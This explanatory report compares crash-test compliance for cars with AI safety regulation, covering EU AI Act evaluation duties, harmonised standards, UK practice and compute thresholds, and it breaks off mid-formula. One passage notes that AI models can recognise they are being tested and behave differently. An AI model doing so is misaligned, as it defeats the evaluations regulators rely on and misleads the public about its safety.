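# Standard Tests and Compliance Metrics for AI Safety Regulation

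## What it means to test an AI system against a rule

AI safety laws increasingly require developers to test their systems, and regulators must judge from the results whether a developer has complied, but the laws rarely specify the test. The European Union's AI Act is a central example. Its rules for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name a protocol, tool or score. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that stems from a model's most powerful capabilities and can spread far enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

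The Act makes evaluation a legal obligation "without stabilizing its technical meaning", as El Filali and Bedar (2026) put it in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, so developers have to work out what an adequate evaluation is. They found much the same in the United States. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not state how much testing is enough. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration ties the evidence to an AI system's intended use and sets no fixed performance threshold. El Filali and Bedar think regulators hold back because evaluation methods change quickly and depend on how a system is built, so a test written into law would soon be out of date. That is plausible, but somebody still has to choose a test, and older safety regimes settled long ago who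 makes that choice.

### One crash test, from legal duty to verdict

On 24 January 2023, a laboratory in Burlington, Wisconsin, ran a Ford Explorer into a rigid wall at 56.24 km/h with a dummy in each front seat. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported a head injury score of 118 for the driver, against a limit of 700. That score is meaningful only because a chain links a legal duty to a standard, a metric, a procedure, an assessor and finally a verdict.

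The legal duty to set vehicle safety standards is about as brief as Article 55. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to issue standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and are "stated in objective terms". Objective here means that compliance depends on instrument readings, and that repeating the test under the same conditions gives the same result.

The detail sits one level down, in the standard. *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes a particular crash. A car travelling straight ahead, at any speed up to 56 km/h, hits a fixed barrier at right angles, with belted dummies the size of an average man in the front outer seats. The standard also limits what the dummies' sensors may register. Each of these limits applies to a compliance metric, a quantity that decides whether a product meets a requirement.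 The metric for the head is

$$\mathrm{HIC}_{15}=\max_{t_1,t_2}\,(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

where $a(t)$ is the acceleration of the dummy's head in multiples of gravity, time runs in seconds, and the window from $t_1$ to $t_2$ lasts at most 15 milliseconds. In words: average the acceleration over a short window, raise the average to the power 2.5, multiply by the length of the window, and keep the worst window in the crash. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration raises the score more than fivefold. A steady 74 g for the full 15 milliseconds would just break the limit of 700. The chest has its own limits, 60 g (except for spikes that add up to no more than 3 milliseconds) and 63 mm of compression.

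To run the test, a laboratory also needs a validation protocol, a written procedure that fixes the object of the test, its conditions, the scoring and the reporting. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 208, Occupant Crash Protection* (2008) is one example, and it covers how to calibrate and position the dummies. Before the first crash, the laboratory submits its own step-by-step version, with the accuracy and calibration date of every instrument, and waits for written approval. The procedure does not replace the standard and can set milder conditions, so a manufacturer that runs only NHTSA's version of the test has no guarantee of compliance.

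The manufacturer first assesses and certifies its own cars. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency's compliance office then checks them. Each year the office selects some models, buys them from ordinary dealers so that it gets what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to crash them. If a reading exceeds its limit, the office investigates, and the case can end in a recall. During the investigation, the manufacturer may inspect the wreck, check the calibration records and question the laboratory's staff. Even if every reading is under its limit, the agency issues no certificate or sticker of approval.

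The Explorer crash was part of NHTSA's consumer-rating programme, which informs buyers but does not enforce rules. It had the same form as the compliance crash and used Standard 208's thresholds for the driver's head and chest compression. The metric detected a failure in an older test. In February 2003 a laboratory crashed a 2002 Saturn Vue at 48 km/h, a lower speed than the Explorer's, and the airbags did not fire. NHTSA recorded a driver's head score of 1,013 and a chest acceleration of 63.8 g, both over the limit.

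### The same links for an AI model

In AI, a model is a very large mathematical function that takes text or other input and produces an output. A developer sets its parameters by training it on data. People usually use a model as part of a system, which also includes instructions, filters and often a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. A model that works through a scaffold is usually called an agent.

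A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Even MMLU has more than one scoring method. A tester can read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter, or let the model write an answer and grade the text. According to El Filali and Bedar, reading off probabilities takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it may inflate the scores of models that happen to suit the question format.

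Regulators concerned with severe harm rely on two more specific kinds of test. A capability test measures how much a model can do in a dangerous area, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around those abilities hold up when someone tries to get past them. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, that is a good result in a safeguard test, but it hinders a capability test because the testers still do not know whether the model could have explained.

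With these terms, the links of the crash test map onto Article 55 roughly as follows.

| Link | Car in the United States | Model with systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Objective safety standards, which every car must meet | Evaluation with standardised protocols and tools |
| Standard | Standard No. 208 | A code of practice, until a harmonised European standard appears |
| Metric | Head score, chest acceleration and others, each with a limit | None in Article 55; in practice, benchmark scores and other test results |
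| Procedure | NHTSA's laboratory procedure | The developer's own, unless a code or standard supplies one |
| Assessor | The manufacturer, then a laboratory under contract to NHTSA | The developer, then the European Commission |
| Verdict | All readings under their limits, or an investigation | A judgement about whether the developer's means of compliance are adequate |

The two columns are similar in the top rows but differ from the metric down. Without an agreed quantity and a limit, the procedure has nothing definite to measure and the verdict becomes a matter of judgement. A harmonised standard would give developers who follow it a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would treat them as compliant on the points it covers unless someone shows otherwise. How much this helps depends on what the standard specifies.

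### Where the comparison fails

There are reasons to doubt that an AI version of Standard 208 would work as well as the original did for cars.

A car has a fixed design, so NHTSA can buy an Explorer from a dealer and treat it as a fair specimen of the others. Even for cars this assumption is imperfect, since head injury scores varied widely when the agency crashed 12 consecutively built Chevrolet Citations in the 1980s. An AI developer, by contrast, can change a model's instructions, tools or filters after release, and customers can build scaffolds that the developer never saw. El Filali and Bedar count prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software as part of what an evaluation measures, and note that details as small as the spacing of the input can shift a score considerably. The tester therefore has to decide which configuration of the system to test before starting.

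A car also has known uses, and engineers can list the main ways it crashes. No such list exists for a general-purpose model, which the EU AI Act defines as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into many other products. A tester can sample from those uses but has no obvious way to show that the sample includes the dangerous ones.

The Saturn's high readings were traced directly to airbags that had not fired. A bad score on an AI capability or safeguard test, by contrast, may not point to any part that an engineer could replace, because developers do not program a model's behaviour line by line. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from testing, describes that behaviour as emergent, arising from the interplay of many components.

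Car regulators have met milder versions of these problems. Some cars have seat sensors that recognise humans but not dummies, so their airbags would stay off in a crash test. Standard 208 requires their manufacturers to give NHTSA the equipment to bypass the sensor. AI models can also recognise that they are in a test and may behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AI developers have no comparably dependable bypass. Some vehicles also have designs so novel that the existing procedures cannot test them. NHTSA (2020) took the position that the procedures govern the agency's own testing, and that manufacturers need not design vehicles to suit them. Untestable designs are only an occasional problem for car regulators, but new AI designs arrive all the time.

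### Verification, validation and three kinds of standard

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation, though both are often called "testing." Verification means checking whether the developer built the product to its specification. Validation means checking whether the product does what people need in actual use. A crash test verifies that a car meets the limits in Standard 208. Validation would establish whether cars that do well in such crashes also protect their occupants on real roads, and the evidence on this was less reassuring than one might expect.

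GAO's *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, compared scores from the crash tests used for consumer ratings with death rates in real frontal collisions. The two were related, mainly because the worst-scoring fifth of cars had significantly higher death rates. The other four fifths did not differ significantly from one another. Frontal collisions also made up only slightly more than half of the accidents that caused injuries. GAO could not run the same analysis on the compliance tests, because there had been only 145 of them in six years and most scores were far below the limits. So a mature test with a precise metric could identify bad cars but was little help in ranking the rest. The rating tests probably still did some good. The average risk of serious injury in them fell from over 0.5 in 1980 to under 0.2 in 1993, and GAO attributed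 part of that fall to the crash-test programmes.

For an AI model, verification might mean checking that a filter blocks every category of request on the developer's own list. Validation would mean finding out whether people who intend harm can still get serious help from the released product. Article 55 mostly calls for validation, since it asks for testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Validation is harder, and it also depends on deciding how much harm is acceptable, which no test can do. El Filali and Bedar make that decision part of risk assessment, which also sets out the possible harms, and distinguish it from evaluation, which finds out whether and how often failures occur. Standard 208 already sets the acceptable level, at 700. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks as well as to evaluate their models, but it states no acceptable level.

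The word "standard" hides a similar ambiguity. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, collect examples that fall into three kinds:

- Process standards concern how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for managing AI within a company. An auditor can confirm that the company has the right procedures without ever testing a model, and a well-run company can still release a dangerous one.
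- Product standards concern how the thing itself performs. Standard 208 is one, and the U.S. Code describes vehicle safety standards in general as minimum standards for performance. An AI example is IEEE 7001, which defines testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.
- Measurement standards concern how to obtain a result. ISO/IEC TS 4213 gives methods for assessing how well a machine-learning system sorts items into classes, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks. A standard of this kind can make two results comparable and still leave open which result is good enough.

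The phrase "standardised protocols and tools" in Article 55 reads most naturally as a call for measurement standards. If so, regulators would still have no pass mark, even with a complete set of these standards.

### Who does what

Legislators write the duty, usually in general terms. Regulators interpret and enforce it, but their interpretation is not final. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models says that the Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, though these are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and IEEE write the technical documents. In Agarwal and Nene's scheme, these bodies own both the standards and the assessment procedures, academia and industry supply the tools and metrics, and developers and auditors run certification. The scheme's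 two case studies concern fairness and incident reporting, so it is less clear how well it fits tests for dangerous capabilities.

Private assessors, including auditors, testing laboratories and specialist evaluation groups, check developers' claims, often at the developer's invitation and with whatever access the developer grants. Government AI institutes test models and develop methods, which makes them AI's closest equivalent to NHTSA's laboratories, though the resemblance is currently weak in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a federal centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, whereas NHTSA publishes its crash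 data. In September President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration had not said how it would monitor them when the story was published.

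## How a legal duty becomes a technical standard

Since 1985 the European Union has kept much of the technical detail out of its product laws. The laws state "essential requirements", and European standards supply the detail. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and someone has to define that level in terms a company can check. The Act also allows standards for general-purpose models, but so far the work has gone into high-risk systems.

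### The European route

The process starts with a standardisation request from the European Commission. For AI, the Commission sent one in May 2023 to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, and replaced it with an amended request in June 2025. The Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a question-and-answer page, lists ten areas the standards should cover: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the formal process of showing that a system meets the requirements.

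JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies and work by consensus. The European Commission may not write or change the technical content, but it sends non-voting observers. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the Commission counted seven observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts and try to catch drafts that the Commission would later have to reject. Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental interests. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

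When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, and national standards bodies collect comments. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), stakeholders in a member country can comment even if they don't belong to its standards body. A formal vote normally follows, and then CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed it. The reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard must fit EU law and leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests must be reproducible, so that compliance can be verified objectively. American law sets much the same requirements for vehicle safety standards. If the European standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex showing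 which clauses cover which legal requirements.

The presumption of conformity protects a provider only then. "Provider" is the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The burden of proof is then on public authorities, but only for what the standard covers. A standard on logging, for example, doesn't help a provider whose system's accuracy is in doubt. This limit comes from Article 40 of the Act, and the European Commission repeated it when it drafted the second request. Providers may also show compliance without using the standard, but then they have to make the whole argument themselves.

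The European Parliament or a member state can object that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. If CEN and CENELEC deliver inadequate standards, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

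### EN 18286, the first to arrive

The first AI Act standard to complete this route was EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, when it was still a draft, prEN 18286. *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a post on the German consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz, dates the finished standard to the summer of 2026. The Commission announced the reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The standard therefore went from enquiry to legal effect in just under a year.

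Strictly speaking, EN 18286 obliges nobody to do anything, because standards are voluntary. The obligation is in Article 17 of the Act. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system and to document it in written policies, procedures and instructions. These have to cover, among other things:

- how the provider will comply with the Act, including when it modifies the system
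- how it designs the system and controls its quality
- which tests it carries out before, during and after development, and how often
- how it manages data and risks
- how it monitors the system after release and reports serious incidents
- which managers and staff are accountable for what

EN 18286 gives providers a recognised way to meet this duty, but it does not measure how well an AI system works. In terms of the crash-test chain, the EU has completed a standard but still has no metric. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applications might require a monthly test on 500 past applications, with a manager signing off the results. An auditor can confirm that the tests took place and that the manager signed. But because EN 18286 is a quality management standard, it does not specify how many applications are enough or what error rate is tolerable.

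The standard also does not quite fit the Commission's checklist, in which the Commission prefers requirements on a product's design and properties to requirements on a company's competence or resources. But Article 17 is about how a company works, so a standard for it could hardly avoid covering that.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Before EN 18286 existed, companies could already get a certificate for their management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international process standard from 2023. The certificate means that an auditor has found that a company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews meet the standard.

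An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not referenced the standard in the Official Journal. CEN's agreements with ISO allow it to adopt international standards in full, but the Commission considered this one for Article 17 and decided it was unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

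ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in a management system usually means uncertainty about the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the job-application software wrongly rejects older applicants, the harm to them counts under the Act even if the company never suffers for it. The ISO standard also tells companies to assess effects on individuals and society, which narrows the gap. Still, the Commission wanted a system built around compliance with the Act, so it requested a new standard, EN 18286. A company with an ISO certificate has probably done part of the work for EN 18286, but it would have to show that it meets the remaining requirements.

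### Why the other standards are late

EN 18286 was the only requested standard ready by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site on standards and quality, lists the numbers of most of the others. The enquiry drafts, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), give dates for two of them, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the dates of the German enquiry.

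| Subject | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Reference in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft of May 2026; German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
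| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | In development |

For the last row, an older list from Portail Qualité had accuracy and robustness as the second part of prEN 18229, but JTC 21 has since given that number to transparency. Robustness is how well a system works despite errors, unusual inputs and attempts to disrupt it. It is one of the areas where a standard would come closest to an actual test.

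The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, partly because the work began before the law was settled. The Commission recalled in its second request that the first had concerned a proposal for the Act. Legislators then changed the proposal, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, 14 months after the first request.

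In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. JTC 21 has since been preparing an overview to help with the last of these problems. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, with no requirements and no presumption of conformity.

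Some of the delay probably comes from how the committee works. Slides on JTC 21 in a Council of the European Union document include a request for national bodies to send high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus and to support newly appointed experts. This suggests that some comments have been poor or some experts inexperienced. The difficulty of writing detailed requirements may have a deeper cause. A general robustness standard has to cover both software that ranks job applications and software that controls a machine, and a requirement precise enough to test in one case may make no sense in the other.

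### The fast track and the new deadlines

At their meeting from 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what the two organisations called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to enquiry. If the enquiry had a positive outcome, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. ETUC reported that the committee also adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

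Even so, the German enquiry on risk management closed only seven weeks before the end of 2026, so that target looks very hard to meet.

On 29 May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amends the AI Act to give companies more time to comply. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason given in the regulation is that the standards explaining how to meet these rules were not yet available.

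### Does speed weaken consensus?

One argument for the fast track is that companies need the text well before the duties apply. Without it, each has to work out alone what an "appropriate level" of robustness is, which is hardest for small companies. Delay also harms the people the Act protects, who will wait another 16 months for the rules on recruitment software. The Commission has considered issuing guidance to fill the gap, but guidance carries no presumption of conformity. An imperfect standard that JTC 21 starts to revise straight after publication could well be better than another year without one. CEN and CENELEC add that the measure is temporary and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

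The objection is that the fast track undermines the purpose of the enquiry, which is the main opportunity for people outside the committee to read and criticise a complete draft. A good criticism may change nothing until the second version, and in the meantime companies that follow the first version could already benefit from the presumption of conformity. Skipping the formal vote also removes the point at which national bodies could reject the final text. I expect this to matter most for the disputed drafts, where consensus was hard to reach.

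But slow procedures also make it harder for some groups to take part. The Commission's evaluation of the standards system found that long procedures and the cost of taking part were among the main difficulties for the four funded organisations. One of them, the trade union confederation, receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on all standards, not only those for AI.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

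Outsiders also find it hard to tell who the committee's experts work for. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. In response, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21's working groups.

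That figure is fairly weak evidence against the complaint. A headcount does not show who writes the text, and an "independent" expert may have clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose theirs. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and its membership list gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer. The code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

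The legal argument was about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the disclosure of harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission maintains that this applies only once a standard's reference is in the Official Journal. It argued that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on such preparatory documents, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

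Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the register entry for the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) asked the Commission to improve transparency through the organisations that draft the standards. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act. However, the Commission has proposed a law to replace the 2012 regulation that governs European standards, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), and this creates an opening for reform.

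### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards covers the duty in Article 55 to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for such models. It points developers instead to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document it has endorsed, which includes testing requirements. Independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, much faster than JTC 21 has produced most of its standards.

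Article 55 allows developers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Commission describes the Code as a practical tool similar to a harmonised standard, and following it is good evidence of compliance. But European Parliament Research stresses that only a standard can give a developer the legal protection of a presumption of conformity.

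The difference may be small in everyday practice. The Commission endorsed the Code and enforces the Act, so it would be awkward for it to penalise a developer for following the Code. The difference would matter more in court, where judges are not bound by the Commission's view of the Code.

### Starting from practice in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is trying to develop standards by starting with best practice instead of a legal duty. Its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most capable models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The institute wants to work with developers and others to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says explicitly that it does not seek to mandate requirements. The post followed the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards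 principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

There is a good argument for this order. The institute says that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. A committee that starts from a legal text may spend years on untried requirements, whereas best practice can draw on tests that people have already run. The institute has three years of experience with such tests. Developers and officials can also revise an informal practice without a public enquiry or a reference in an official journal.

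The weakness is that developers can decline to take part. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They think its access to unreleased models has been under threat. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the same problem in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy, along with the need to define harms and acceptable risks and to verify safety claims independently. Best practice that needs the developers' agreement may also settle close to what they already do. Unless Parliament creates a legal duty, a developer that later abandons the practice breaks no rule.

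## How regulators decide which models the rules cover

The testing duty in Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Because nobody can measure systemic risk directly, regulators need a simpler quantity to decide which developers have to test. The EU and California both chose the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which legal duties apply.

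The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model above it has systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model lacks the high-impact capabilities that the rule targets. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes a successful argument as a waiver. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

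California's SB 53, a law on transparency and incident reporting, has a threshold ten times higher. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. Its stricter duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This spares small companies, but it also means two developers with identical models can have different duties.

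### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 operations. The training software then works out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about twice as much, so another 4.

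The definition of $N$ matters most for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion of them are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.2\times10^{10}) \times (1.55\times10^{13}) \approx 3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

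This is less than a third of the EU threshold. Wrongly counting all the parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25, more than nine times the threshold.

A regulator can check such an estimate against the hardware. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it reaches, and the training time should give roughly the same answer. For example, 2,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of it, would need about 43 days for 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer used that many chips for a year, an estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be hard to believe.

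### What the Commission's guidelines include

The calculation above covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. They also train the model on synthetic data, which other models or its own earlier versions generated. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data. Running a finished model on a benchmark does not count, because the model learns nothing from it.

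Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Kimi K2 on 10 trillion tokens of practice attempts that the model wrote itself. Writing the attempts takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and training on them takes another 6. This adds 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to about 5.5 × 10^24. The model would cross the EU threshold after about 27 trillion tokens of practice, but a developer that applied 6ND only to the pretraining data would miss this because the estimate leaves out the practice compute.

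SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data. So a developer that generates a lot of synthetic data could calculate a lower total under California's law than under EU rules.

If the original developer keeps training a model after release, the guidelines treat it as the same model and add the new compute to the total. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or a third of the relevant threshold if the company can't find out the original figure. For Kimi K2, a third is about 10^24 FLOP, or training on about 5 trillion more tokens. Few companies that adapt a model for their own customers come close to that, so the rule spares most of them a lot of paperwork. However, removing a model's safeguards takes far less training,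 so the size of a modification is a poor guide to its danger.

### Fewer operations for the same ability

A compute threshold works well only if compute tracks capability, and there is strong reason to doubt that it does. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside California's legal definition of a frontier model.

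The statement covers most but not all Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the strongest ones may well have used more training compute than the threshold. One model above the threshold is enough to bring its developer under SB 53, but duties that attach to individual models would still not apply to those below it.

The trend behind Kaplan's statement is algorithmic efficiency, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take

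$$\frac{10^{25}}{6^{t}}\ \text{FLOP}$$

after $t$ years: about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. Efficiency gains cover the whole tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds in about 15 months. The EU's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, 16 months before Kaplan wrote, so the threshold may already be ten times too high for the abilities it originally caught. The sixfold figure is an average with a good deal of uncertainty, and some methods may save less compute on small models than on large ones. But even a threefold yearly gain would cover the gap in just over two years.

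If legislators keep the threshold where it is, models as capable as those it first covered will fall below it, but if they keep lowering it, the rules will cover more and more small developers whose models are far behind the frontier. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. backslashN argues that the problem is bigger for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since clusters too small to monitor could soon be enough to train dangerous models.

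### Why compute is still the first filter

Compute can be a useful trigger for regulation without being a good measure of danger. Its main advantage is that developers can calculate it before the model exists, whereas capability tests require a model to test. Developers have to plan a large training run and secure the chips months ahead, which is why California can regulate a company that has only begun training.

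The amount of compute a developer used is also hard to dispute. Chip records, cloud invoices and electricity bills are evidence of how many chips it ran and for how long. The total doesn't depend on how testers phrased their prompts or how hard they tried, so a developer has much less room to argue about it than about whether its model can help an attacker.

These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests or on a rebuttal. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, so regulators also need a way to cover models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate them. That power only helps if the Commission knows about the model, and developers do not have to notify it of models below the threshold.

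### A classified test in the United States

The US federal government uses capability rather than compute to decide which models to cover. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to "trusted partners" (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this concentration of authority.

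The scheme is voluntary, and the government has no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by its August deadline. But the White House did not release the document, the metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as one of the open questions.

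A test like this has an advantage over a compute threshold because it measures the dangerous ability directly, so a model isn't exempt just because it took little compute to train. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for developers to train for it. But developers can't work out in advance whether their models will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether the benchmark is any good. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so it would presumably miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

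### One score from many benchmarks

A broader option is to combine many benchmarks into a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the paper by Ho and colleagues. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes, the method is item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale even when few models have taken every test. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

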